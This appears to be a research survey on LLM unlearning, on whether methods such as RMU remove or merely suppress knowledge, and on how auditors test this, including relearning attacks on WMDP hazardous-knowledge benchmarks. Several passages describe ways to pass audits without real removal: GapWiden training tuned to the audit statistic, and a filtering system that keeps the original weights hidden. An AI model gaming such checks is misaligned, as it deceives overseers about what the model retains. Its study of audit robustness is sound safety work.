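*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) restored parts of the original model to an unlearned one. Value vectors are stored weights in each layer that help supply the content of an answer, and coefficients set how much of each value vector the layer adds for a given input. Restoring only the value vectors brought back almost nothing, with a recovery score below 0.001. Restoring the coefficients and the attention states (which carry information between positions in the text) brought back most of the knowledge, with a score that peaked above 0.9 on both models. So the unlearned model's own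 value vectors must still have held most of what it needed to answer.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, unlearned facts about celebrities in a Llama model with three billion weights, using gradient ascent, gradient difference, RMU and two other methods. They measured each neuron's influence on the right answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. A positive influence means the neuron makes the answer more likely, and a negative one means less likely. If unlearning had erased the facts, the positive influences should have shrunk. They shrank somewhat, but for most methods the negative influences grew much more. Accuracy on the forget set was 0% after every method, so all of them would have passed a test of the model's outputs. The pattern is what suppression would produce, though the measure is a local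 approximation and a neuron's influence on an answer isn't the same thing as a stored fact.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares activations layer by layer on the same inputs and finds that they stay nearly the same through the first two-thirds of the layers, then diverge sharply. It concludes that unlearning mostly changes how the model produces its output and leaves the encoding of the knowledge largely intact. The similarity in the early layers fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because it doesn't show which facts the activations contain.

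### Dominant and minor components

The studies above locate the changes in particular neurons or layers. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the directions in which activations move and identifies a reason further training can undo the change so easily.

Researchers recorded activations at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on text from the forget set. At each layer, a token's activations form a vector of 4,096 numbers. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these vectors vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction with the most remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The first few directions, called the dominant components, accounted for most of the variation. The rest are called minor components.

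For each direction v_k, they measured how much of the total change from unlearning lay along it, and then how much of that change an attacker reversed by training the model further:

recovery ratio = ⟨h_u − h_r, v_k⟩ / ⟨h_u − h_o, v_k⟩

h_o, h_u and h_r are the activations in the original model, after unlearning and after the further training, and ⟨·, v_k⟩ gives a vector's component along v_k. A ratio of 1 means the further training fully reversed the change, and 0 means it reversed none of it.

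Gradient ascent moved the activations mainly along the dominant components, and further training often reversed more than 90% of that movement. Changes along minor components were smaller but persisted more through further training. The pattern also held for RMU, for forget sets of different sizes, and for fine-tuning that updates only a small set of added weights.

This makes sense if the dominant components reflect what many passages have in common, such as their topic. A change along such a direction affects the whole forget set. When an attacker trains the model on a few of the passages, the training moves the model back along that direction, which helps it recover the other passages too. The parameter a in the extended example plays the same role.

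Xiao and colleagues also derive the pattern mathematically. If σ_k² is the variance along direction k and T_r is the number of steps of further training, then

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T_r)

for some positive constant c, unrelated to the c in RMU. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time training has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 4.5% along the other. The derivation treats the activations as changing linearly with the weights, and it assumes that the attacker's data resemble the forget set, so the exact figures are only a guide.

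### Moving the change to the minor components

Xiao and colleagues used this finding to design Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). Before the run, they compute the average activation on the forget set and the top principal components of the original model. Inside the unlearning loss, they replace the activations h with

P(h) = h − Σ ⟨h, v_k⟩ v_k

which subtracts the part of h that lies along those directions. The loss then puts its pressure mainly on the minor components. They removed 32 directions for two of their datasets and 8 for the third, counting the average as one.

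The experiments combined MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which trains the output of a layer's feed-forward part to stop pointing in its original direction. They also tested MCU on top of Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an earlier method that filters dominant directions out of each weight update.

The forget sets covered 203 WMDP questions on cyber-attacks, 144 WMDP questions on biology, and the dates of twentieth-century events. After unlearning, the researchers trained each model on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the other 20%. The accuracies below are the average probability, in percent, that the model assigned to the right answer before and after this training. Random guessing among four options would score 25.

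| Method | Cyber | Biology | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

MCU adds little to RMU except on the dates. It helps more when added to CIR, though CIR accounts for most of the improvement. On the cyber questions, CIR cut the final accuracy of MLP Breaking from 55.8 to 37.2, and MCU cut it to 31.6. Because the methods start from different accuracies, Xiao and colleagues also compared versions with nearly equal accuracy before the attack. Adding MCU still lowered the final accuracy, from 38.9 to 32.6 on the cyber questions and from 29.6 to 25.4 on biology.

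To check that the choice of directions mattered, they removed 32 middle-ranking or random directions instead. The final accuracy on the cyber questions was then 36.9 with the middle-ranking directions and 37.6 with the random ones, about the same as without MCU. This is good evidence for their explanation. MCU isn't always the best choice, though. Replacing it with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains for weights whose loss stays low under small disturbances, gave 28.5 on the cyber questions but did worse than MCU on biology and the dates.

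The last row of the table is a large improvement over RMU, but resistance to one kind of attack doesn't establish that the knowledge was removed. Xiao and colleagues did not test prompts designed to draw it out. An auditor also couldn't use a replay to tell RMU from the combined method, because both would pass, even though under attack the RMU model returns most of the way to its original accuracy and the other model's accuracy hardly changes.

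### Would a stronger setting remove the knowledge?

A provider might reply that more steps, a larger c or a smaller α would have removed the knowledge. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) gives some support for this. It tests models at intermediate points on a straight line between the original weights and the unlearned ones. Near the original weights, the model stops reproducing the forget set word for word but retains much of the knowledge in it. Accuracy on the content falls only further along the line. A run that stops early may therefore have done little more than prevent word-for-word reproduction.

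Stronger settings also damage knowledge the model should keep. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), a larger c in RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP further but also significantly lowered it on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Some methods harm general knowledge more than the knowledge they target. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, a method called LLMU lowered a seven-billion-weight model's accuracy on hazardous biology only from 65.5% to 59.5%, while its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 45.2%.

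The damage occurs because the same weights serve both kinds of knowledge. To model this, *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) assumes that if a run moves the weights by δ, performance on other tasks satisfies

s(θ₀ + δ) ≤ s(θ₀) + ⟨∇s(θ₀), δ⟩ − (μ/2)‖δ‖²

where θ₀ is the original model, s is its score on those tasks and μ is a positive constant. The middle term is the most a small change could help, and it grows in proportion to the distance moved. The last term is a penalty that grows with the square of the distance, so moving twice as far costs four times as much. Beyond some distance, the penalty must win. This is an assumption about how models behave, not a measured law, but it explains why a provider can't simply keep increasing the strength.

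Providers can reduce the damage that unlearning does to knowledge the model should keep. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) attributes this damage to the part of each forgetting update that changes the loss on retained data, and proposes removing that part. The damage also depends on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models using the same data and unlearning methods, and found better results in those whose internal representations kept the knowledge to be forgotten further apart from the knowledge to be kept.

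Another remedy is to add whatever the run damaged to the retain set. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) tried this with LLMU. The share of very poor answers fell from 39% to 12% on a set of damaged questions about knowledge adjacent to the forget set. It fell only from 89.7% to 62.0% on another set, which covered less obvious damage, even though those questions were in the retain set.

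*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six methods on three models and found that they tended either to leave knowledge that could be recovered by emphasising keywords in the prompt or to ruin the model's general performance. The results for CIR and MCU suggest that the trade-off isn't always this severe. In the cyber experiment, RMU lowered the MMLU score from 65.1 to 52.8, and further training still brought back most of the knowledge. MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU lowered the score only to 64.7 and held up much better against further training. In that experiment, the direction of the change mattered more than the amount of general damage.

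A model can lose the ability to answer anything while its weights still contain the facts, so severe damage doesn't prove removal. For their main results, Deeb and Roger therefore counted only runs that lowered accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. They also tried much stronger settings, including some with no retain term, and used further training to find out how much of the knowledge was still in the weights.

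## Checking the model's outputs and internal activations

An auditor who has replayed an unlearning run has both the original and the unlearned weights, and so can question both models, compare the probabilities they assign to forget-set text, and read their activations. These tests take little compute because they need little or no further training.

### Accuracy on the forget set

The simplest test is to ask the unlearned model questions about the forget set and count the right answers. The auditor needs only ordinary access to the model. Guessing on WMDP gives a score of about 25%.

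This test catches runs that had no effect. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ran RMU on Qwen3-32B. The model's accuracy on hazardous biology was 81.5% before the run and 83.0% after it. A replay of that run would match the original, but testing the model on a few hundred questions would show that its accuracy had not fallen. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU lowered the same score from 69.8% to 32.9%.

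A low score can also come from a broken model. Gradient ascent lowered the Llama model's biology accuracy to 24.7%, but also lowered its general knowledge accuracy from 65.7% to 26.8%. The auditor therefore has to test knowledge the model should have kept, using the same kind of question.

Answers in the model's own words are harder to mark. Tiwary and colleagues give an example from TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, in which the right answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A reply that named the wrong genre in the same sentence would share most of its words with the right answer, so they count only the content words that are in the right answer and not in the question. This test can miss correct paraphrases. "Novels set in the past" describes the genre but contains neither "historical" nor "fiction", so the test would count the genre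 as forgotten.

An auditor can't tell from the score whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed, regardless of how they mark the answers, as Yang and colleagues' results illustrate. The score also covers only the wordings in the test, and the model may still answer if the question is worded differently.

### The likelihood gap

Tiwary and colleagues base their evidence of deletion on the average gap between the two models' log-probabilities for an answer y to a question x:

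G(x, y) = (1/n) Σₜ [log p₀(yₜ | x, y_<t) − log pᵤ(yₜ | x, y_<t)]

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, yₜ is its t-th token, and y_<t is the tokens before it. The probabilities under the original and unlearned models are p₀ and pᵤ. The auditor needs token probabilities from both models, which a user of an ordinary chat service doesn't get.

Suppose the original model gives the World Health Organization's founding year, 1948, a probability of 0.9, and the unlearned model gives it 0.01. If the year is a single token, the gap in log-probability is log 90, or about 4.5. A model that had never learned the answer and gave 1948 and 1949 a probability of 0.5 each would have a gap of only log 1.8, or about 0.6. The larger gap is worse evidence of removal here, because the very low probability singles out the right year.

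Tiwary and colleagues turn the gaps into an audit by calculating the probability that a randomly chosen forget-set example has a larger gap than a randomly chosen retain-set example. This probability, called the AUROC, is 0.5 if the gaps don't separate the two sets and 1 if they separate them perfectly.

A high AUROC shows that the run affected the two sets differently, but the model may still have forgotten very little. Gradient ascent on the smallest TOFU forget set scored 0.983 with an eight-billion-weight Llama model, although the model's answers still contained 72.5% of the content it should have lost. The AUROC can also be low when the model reproduces almost nothing from either set, as with an RMU run on the Harry Potter part of another benchmark, MUSE, where it was 0.529.

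The score also depends on the choice of statistic. Tiwary and colleagues tried the likelihood gap and three alternatives, and reported whichever separated the sets best for each method, model and forget set. One gradient difference run scored 1.0 on three of the statistics and 0.0 on the fourth. An auditor should choose the statistic before seeing the results.

A provider who knows the statistic can train a model to score well on it. Tiwary and colleagues do this openly, with an extra round of training called GapWiden. It penalises any forget-set answer whose gap is below 6 and holds the retain-set gaps near zero. At a gap of 6, the unlearned model gives each token about 1/400 of its original probability, on average. They applied this training to models that scored below 0.95 and continued until the models passed. On the largest TOFU forget set, it raised the score for gradient ascent from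 0.623 to 1.000. A score obtained this way shows that the extra training worked, but it shows very little about what knowledge remains in the model.

In the final system, the unlearned model only filters the original model's drafts. If a draft fails, the system blocks that draft's content words and tries again, up to three times. If no draft passes, it returns the one with the lowest gap. On the largest forget set, the audit score averaged 0.997 across eleven unlearning methods, and the answers left out an average of 93% of the content that the model should have lost.

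The system gets those scores while still containing all of the original weights. One invented author in TOFU teaches at the University of Karachi. The final system replied that she had no tie to any educational institution. The original model wrote that reply, but it gives the right answer when nothing filters it. Replaying the unlearning run would not expose this arrangement, since the unlearned weights are genuine and the provider does use them. The auditor has to find out which weights produce the text users see.

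Tiwary and colleagues designed the system for a provider who keeps both sets of weights secret. They warn that someone who obtained either set might be able to use the gap between the two to extract the deleted data.

### Information in the activations

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* reports that models have passed output tests even though their internal representations had not changed. Researchers have therefore also developed tests that use the activations.

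Goel and colleagues measure how much a model's activations reveal about whether a text belonged to the forget set. Let Y be that yes-or-no label, and let B and U be the activations in the original and unlearned models. Their audit splits the information in the original model into two parts:

I(Y; B) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

Unlearned knowledge is information about Y that only the original model's activations carry, while residual knowledge is information that the activations of both the original and unlearned models carry. To estimate residual knowledge, the auditor trains a simple classifier on each model's final-layer activations to predict Y, and also trains the two classifiers to agree in their predictions. The estimate is the initial uncertainty about Y minus the classifiers' average error, both in bits. The auditor needs activations from both models and a set of labelled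 texts.

On TOFU, an eight-billion-weight Llama model had 0.41 bits of residual knowledge after gradient ascent and 0.08 after RMU. A model retrained without the forget set had 0.002, so the measure falls almost to zero when the training data never included the texts. Residual knowledge also gives some warning of whether attacks that fine-tune the unlearned model will succeed. For the Llama models, its correlation with attack success was 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data.

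The estimate is a lower bound on residual knowledge, because a better classifier might find information that these simple ones missed. Goel and colleagues argue that this suits an audit, since a high score is enough to fail a run. They also suggest that confidence in the unlearning grows as residual knowledge approaches zero, and that a value close enough to zero might serve as a certificate. That may be true of the actual residual knowledge, but a low estimate doesn't show that the actual amount is low.

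Their results also show how rough the estimates are. The two parts should add up to the information in the original model, so the total should be the same for every unlearning method. For the Llama model, the total is 0.63 bits with gradient ascent and 0.89 bits with RMU. That difference of 0.26 bits is more than three times RMU's residual score of 0.08 bits, so an auditor shouldn't draw strong conclusions from a score that small.

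Even a perfect estimate would concern only the label Y, so a score of zero would not show that the model had lost the facts in the text.

### Evidence that a run took place

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* proposes a different test of the activations, Representation Unlearning Verification. The auditor runs the same images through the original and unlearned versions of an image classifier and measures four kinds of change:

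- which units respond most strongly to an image
- the direction of its activation vector
- which other images have the most similar activations
- how close it lies to other images of its class

The auditor compares these changes on the forget set with those on an equal number of retained images. It then shuffles the labels "forget" and "retain" many times to see how large a difference arises by chance. The model passes if at least two of the four differences are large enough.

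The test's accuracy, meaning the share of genuine unlearning runs it accepted, was 98.9% when the request covered a whole class of images and 94.9% when it covered individual images. Those runs included four approximate methods as well as exact retraining, and nobody checked whether the approximate methods had removed the information. A pass is therefore evidence that an unlearning run targeting the right data took place, which a replay establishes more firmly. The test is more useful when the provider has no transcript.

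The test can also pass incomplete unlearning. In one experiment, the researchers retrained a classifier but left out only three quarters of the images they were asked to remove. The test still accepted 84% of these models when the request covered a whole class and 65% when it covered individual images. But when the researchers instead trained the model further on the forget set with the correct labels, which strengthens the knowledge, the test rejected 97% and 93% of the results, respectively.

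The auditor needs activations from both models but not their weights or gradients. Unless it has the weights and can extract the activations itself, it has to trust that they come from the submitted model. All the experiments used image classifiers, so the accuracy figures don't carry over to language models.

### Changes in sensitivity

TRIAGE, the framework that Ataee and Triantafillou developed, uses gradients instead of activations. For each weight θᵢ, it averages the squared gradient of the loss over a set of texts:

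Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

A large Fᵢ means that a small change in that weight would strongly affect how well the model predicts those texts. If F is the list of these values for the original model and F′ the list for the unlearned one, the structural shift is

‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖ × 100%

TRIAGE also measures the change in the curvature of the loss, but classifies runs by the shift alone. The auditor needs the weights and the ability to compute gradients. One evaluation took two to three hours on a machine with three GPUs for models of up to eight billion weights.

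The framework calculates the shift separately for the forget set, related material that the model should keep, and general text. With RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 7.05% on hazardous text, 6.04% on related harmless text and 0.24% on general text. RMU barely affected general text, but it affected harmless biology text almost as much as hazardous biology text.

Ataee and Triantafillou then trained the unlearned models on 50 forget-set documents, five times over, and measured how much accuracy the models regained. The table shows five of the runs. RSV is a method related to RMU, and DPO and NPO train the model to treat forget-set answers as undesirable. The shifts are averages over biology and cyber-attack texts. The original model scored 69.8% on biology.

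| Method | Shift on hazardous text | Shift on general text | Biology accuracy after unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSV | 0.03% | 0.23% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| DPO | 7.60% | 0.22% | 64.1% | 69.8% |
| NPO | 6.06% | 1.85% | 52.9% | 69.4% |
| RMU | 7.05% | 0.24% | 32.9% | 69.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 15.26% | 24.7% | 24.7% |

The RMU model regained an average of 27.4 percentage points across biology and cyber-attack questions. RMU versions of a smaller Llama model and Zephyr-7B regained 18.1 and 27.8 points, respectively. RMU versions of Qwen3-32B regained 0.1 points because the run had removed nothing.

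Across the 11 Llama-3.1-8B models that Ataee and Triantafillou attacked, the shift on hazardous text and the recovered accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.65. Models with a larger shift tended to recover more accuracy, so a provider cannot present a large shift as a sign of durable removal.

Most of the correlation probably has a simple explanation. A run that changes nothing leaves no accuracy to recover, and a collapsed model can't recover with so little training. The five runs between these extremes lowered forget-set accuracy without wrecking the model, and each regained about 95% or more of what it had lost. They removed different amounts of accuracy, but nearly the same share came back in each. With only 11 models, the correlation is little evidence for anything beyond this.

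Ataee and Triantafillou warn that a shift may reflect removal, suppression or a change in how the model expresses the knowledge. A small shift is also ambiguous. Most runs on TOFU produced almost no shift, which could mean that the runs failed or that removing a few recently learned biographies takes only a small change.

### Why a fail counts for more than a pass

If an unlearned model answers questions about the forget set correctly far more often than chance, it still has the knowledge, whatever other tests show. A pass means only that one set of questions or one type of classifier didn't detect the knowledge, which can be weak evidence that it is gone. In the RMU run on Llama-3.1-8B, 50 documents took the model from 32.9% back to 69.4%.

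Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a run removed the knowledge or suppressed it. If every model that has lost the knowledge passes the accuracy test, and 90% of models that suppress it also pass, a pass raises the probability of removal from 50% to about 53%, and a fail lowers it to zero. The 90% is an assumption, but we would expect a high pass rate from suppression because gradient ascent, RMU and similar methods train a model to do badly on forget-set text. If the provider tuned the run against the auditor's own test, a pass is even weaker evidence of removal.

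Some failed checks are stronger evidence than others. A correct answer disproves the extraction claim but not the influence claim, since the model may have learned the answer from retained data. Retained data can also cause a small likelihood gap. Representation Unlearning Verification rejected about 5% of genuine runs when testing individual images, so a single rejection on one image is only a reason to investigate. High residual knowledge is more serious if a retrained model scores near zero on the same texts.

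Running the quick tests first makes sense because a clear failure can end the audit within hours. If the model passes them all, the auditor still needs to run a relearning attack, which is a stronger test because it can bring back knowledge that the quick tests don't detect.

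## Testing for hidden knowledge by relearning

In a relearning attack, the auditor trains the unlearned model a little further and measures whether the lost knowledge comes back. Training on Ataee and Triantafillou's 50 documents restored almost all of an RMU model's accuracy on hazardous biology, but the documents were about hazardous biology. A model that had never known the subject could have learned some of it from them, so the recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge was still in the weights.

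### Recovery or re-teaching

In early relearning tests, researchers counted the training steps or examples a model needed to regain its accuracy, and took a quick return as a sign of hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger object that this count has no reliable baseline. If accuracy returns after 40 steps, the auditor still has to know how many steps a model without the knowledge would take. A slow return is just as hard to interpret, because some unlearning methods deliberately make a model harder to train, which can delay the return without removing any knowledge.

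Some relearning tests train on very little data, which reduces the risk of re-teaching because a few examples can't teach a model much. Deeb and Roger place two 2024 papers in this group: *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned LLMs through Targeted Relearning Attacks*, by Hu, Fu and colleagues, and *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, by Łucki, Wei and colleagues. Both test whether a little training can bring the knowledge back. However, a few examples may not be enough to expose well-hidden knowledge.

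Even training on text unrelated to the forget set can bring back unlearned knowledge, an effect researchers call benign relearning. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, credit this finding to Hu and colleagues, among others. Later work widened the range of attacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of models whose weights anyone can download, cites Łucki and colleagues and Che and colleagues (2025) for the finding that a safeguard can withstand some kinds of tampering and fail against others.

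*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of benign relearning in versions of Zephyr-7B unlearned with three methods: RMU, ELM and the paper's own K-FADE. Unlearning had lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.3% to about 30%. After 200 steps of training on general Wikipedia text, the RMU and ELM models were back at their original scores. At eight passages a step, they had trained on only 1,600 passages. That much general text could hardly have taught a model the answers to specialist questions, so the weights must have still held most of those answers after unlearning.

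K-FADE withstood training on the Wikipedia text better, but not training on harmless biology papers or on a small part of the forget set. The earlier objection applies here, since biology papers can teach some biology. Unrelated text avoids that problem but is a weak test, because training on it does little to make the model start answering questions about the forget set. An auditor needs training data close enough to the forget set to undo the suppression, but with none of the test answers in it.

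### Training on one part and testing on another

Deeb and Roger get such data by splitting the forgotten facts themselves. Their test has four steps:

1. Collect facts that the original model knew and that the provider tried to remove, chosen so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
2. Split the facts at random into a training part, T, and a test part, V.
3. Train the unlearned model on T.
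4. Measure its accuracy on V.

The unlearning run covered both parts, so whatever suppresses the answers in V probably suppresses those in T as well. Training on T rewards the model for giving such answers again. If this weakens the suppression in general, the model also starts giving the answers in V, which must come from its weights because T doesn't contain them. For example, learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help a model guess that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If the auditor draws the split after the unlearning run, the provider can't have treated the facts in V differently.

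Deeb and Roger built four datasets:

| Dataset | Content | How the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the twentieth century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | General knowledge questions, grouped into ten categories that share little information | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions on hazardous biology and cyber-attacks, with overlapping questions taken out | Pretraining |
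| Random Birthdays | Randomly generated names and years of birth | Fine-tuning before the experiment |

Each test used five parts of 157 questions each. Four of them (628 questions) formed T, and the fifth formed V. For MMLU, the parts were whole categories, and the other five categories served as the retain set.

WMDP needed the most preparation. The original benchmark has near-duplicates, such as two questions about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. If one were in T and the other in V, training on the first would reveal the answer to the second. Other questions test a skill, such as reading code, so training on some improves performance on the rest. The filter kept only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cyber questions. Most of the discarded questions would probably not have caused leaks, but avoiding leaks matters more here than keeping a large set.

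The unlearning runs used plain sentences, while the further training and the test used four-option multiple-choice questions. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, trained for up to six passes through T, and kept the best result. They did this for two choices of V, so each unlearned model needed twelve training runs. With 314 test questions in total, the sampling error is at most about 5.5 percentage points.

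The design works only if T teaches nothing about V. To check this for the birthdays, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of them, trained it on T and tested it on V. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. The small excess probably comes from reporting the best of many settings, though T might also teach a little about V. They could not run this check on the other three datasets, because the model had learned those facts in pretraining and they had no version that hadn't. For those datasets, the argument that T teaches nothing about V depends on how they chose the questions.

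### Working out a recovery rate

Deeb and Roger summarise each test in one number:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

The original model gets the same training because practice with multiple-choice questions can change a model's score even if it has forgotten nothing.

Take some invented figures. The original model answers 126 of the 157 test questions correctly after training on T, or 80%. The unlearned model answers 47 correctly straight after the unlearning run, or 30%, which looks like successful forgetting. After training on T, it answers 113 correctly, or 72%. The recovery rate is

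113 / 126 = 0.90

so the attack brought accuracy back to 90% of the original level.

This ratio doesn't fall to zero when the knowledge is gone. A model that guessed would still answer about 39 of the 157 questions correctly, for a recovery rate of 39/126, or 31%. Subtracting the expected number of lucky guesses from both figures gives

(113 − 39) / (126 − 39) = 0.85

which is the share of the original model's knowledge, beyond guessing, that came back.

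The result also puts a lower limit on the information in the weights. Identifying the right answer among four equally likely options takes 2 bits. Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, implies that a model that picks the right answer 72% of the time must have at least 0.70 bits about each answer on average. If the facts are independent, T cannot have supplied that information. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal requires zero bits, so a model with these figures would clearly fail it.

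### Pretrained facts come back

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The methods were gradient difference, RMU, and random incorrect answer, which trains the model on sentences that state the wrong options as facts.

On the three datasets of pretrained facts, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. There was little sign that any method had removed the facts, including gradient difference, which Ren and colleagues count among the methods meant to remove knowledge.

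Stronger unlearning settings didn't prevent recovery. On the Years dataset, Deeb and Roger ran RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, yet the forgotten dates still largely came back after training on T. Accuracy often recovered even when the unlearning loss had no retain term, so the need to protect other knowledge can't explain why these methods failed to remove the facts. Deeb and Roger also recovered most of the lost accuracy in an RMU version of Zephyr-7B released by the method's developers, which makes it unlikely that their own RMU runs failed because of poor implementation.

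The birthdays gave a different result. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and random incorrect answer had rates below 35%. If the original model scored about 98% on the birthdays, then based on the 31.2% in the control, a model with no knowledge of them would have a recovery rate of around 32%. A rate below 35% is therefore roughly what we would expect if the run had removed the facts.

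In an earlier version of the experiment, the attack did recover the information, but the set of birthdays contained a few duplicate names with different dates. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery for gradient difference and random incorrect answer disappeared. A few faulty entries had reversed the conclusion, so an auditor should check the test facts as carefully as the model.

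Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which another short round of training can easily reverse. They tested only one fine-tuned dataset, but the result is a reason for caution about benchmarks such as TOFU, where the model learns about invented authors just before it has to forget them. A provider's success on TOFU may not show that the method works on knowledge from pretraining.

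### A test on knowledge known to be present

A low recovery rate could mean that the attack was too weak. To check, Deeb and Roger ran it on a model that they knew still contained the facts. This was the model they had built by teaching birthdays to the first half of the layers and then running gradient difference on only the second half. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so the model had to suppress some birthdays and still give others, rather than refuse to give any.

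| Stage | Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays |
|---|---|
| After learning the birthdays | 98% |
| After gradient difference on the second half of the layers | 35% |
| After training on T | 83% |

The unlearning took many attempts to get working, but the relearning attack succeeded without repeated trials. The test can therefore find birthdays that gradient difference has hidden one person at a time. This makes the low recovery rates in the main birthday experiment better evidence of removal, though unlearning there could change all the model's layers and may have hidden the facts in some other way.

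The attack also fell short of the full 98%, even though the layers that had learned the birthdays never changed. After allowing for guessing, it recovered about four fifths of the model's original knowledge. An 85% recovery rate therefore doesn't show that the run removed the other 15%.

### How much further training defences withstand

Many newer methods aim for tamper resistance, which means making a model resist further training. Casper and colleagues find that further training has consistently undone leading unlearning methods within dozens of steps. The best defences last longer, but only for several hundred steps or so when people other than their developers test them. Defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples.

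Part of that gap comes from using different units. One step processes a whole batch, so at 16 examples a step, 300 steps cover 4,800 examples. An auditor needs to convert two claims of resistance to the same unit before comparing them. The rest of the gap probably comes from who chooses the attack. Developers tend to test the attacks they had in mind when they designed the defence, while outside testers can look for others. Casper and colleagues add that methods that withstand several rounds of training tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency considerably.

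They also doubt that the number of steps measures a real barrier, because even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Obtaining suitable training data might be harder, but nobody yet knows how much that would hold attackers back. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported the results of adversarial fine-tuning before releasing it.

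A provider that keeps its weights private can also reapply unlearning after further training. McKinney and colleagues saved the change that K-FADE had made to the weights and added it again after the model was trained further. This again lowered accuracy on hazardous biology, even in models trained directly on forget-set text. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could do this after every job with little compute. However, this would keep the knowledge suppressed rather than remove it, and it doesn't help once someone else has the weights.

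### A high benchmark score can disappear

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) presents a method that trains the model to be uncertain about each token of the forget set, and stops raising the uncertainty on a token once it is high enough. Between these updates, the method repairs damage to retained knowledge. On the standard TOFU benchmark, it scored at least 0.80 on all three forget sets with a one-billion-weight Llama model. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines accuracy on retained knowledge with two measures of forgetting. The method also did well against paraphrased questions, jailbreaks and automated searches for adversarial prompts.

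Toufikuzzaman and colleagues then trained the unlearned models on the forget set for a single pass. BLADE's combined score fell by an average of 69%, which would take a score of 0.80 to about 0.25. The score of a competing method, PDU, fell by 61%. They acknowledge the weakness and suggest that BLADE changes the model just enough to erase traces of the forget set from its output, with no safety margin.

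This experiment has the re-teaching problem. The attacker trained on the same facts that were in the test, and a model never trained on TOFU's invented authors could also have learned about them that way. The score also includes retained knowledge, so damage from the extra training could explain some of the fall. The result shows that BLADE doesn't stop a model from learning the facts again. To find out whether the facts were hidden in the model, the researchers would have had to train on some authors and test on others.

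BLADE's design provides more direct evidence, because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. For a seven-billion-weight model, the adapter is about 0.2% of the total. Switching it off restores the original model, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues consider an advantage. If a provider delivers the adapter as a separate part, the original weights are still in the file, and recovering the knowledge doesn't require a relearning attack. If the provider merges the adapter into the weights, users can no longer simply switch it off, and a test on held-out facts becomes informative again.

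### Evidence of stronger resistance

JensUn, a method from Singh and colleagues, provides the best recent evidence that further training doesn't always restore the knowledge. It trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea". Its loss is bounded, unlike that of gradient ascent, and its early updates are gentle, so a long run does little damage to the rest of the model.

The test used 100 questions about five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Challenger disaster. The questions ask for names, dates and places without offering options, so a guess is rarely right. A question counts as remembered if the model answers any of its many rewordings correctly, with or without other questions and answers in the prompt. The original three-billion-weight Llama model remembered 76% of the questions.

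Singh and colleagues then trained the unlearned models further, either on 200 unrelated general knowledge questions or on the retain set, which covers related events:

| Method | Unlearning steps | Remembered after unlearning | After training on unrelated questions | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 400 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| RMU | 400 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
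| JensUn | 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn | 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

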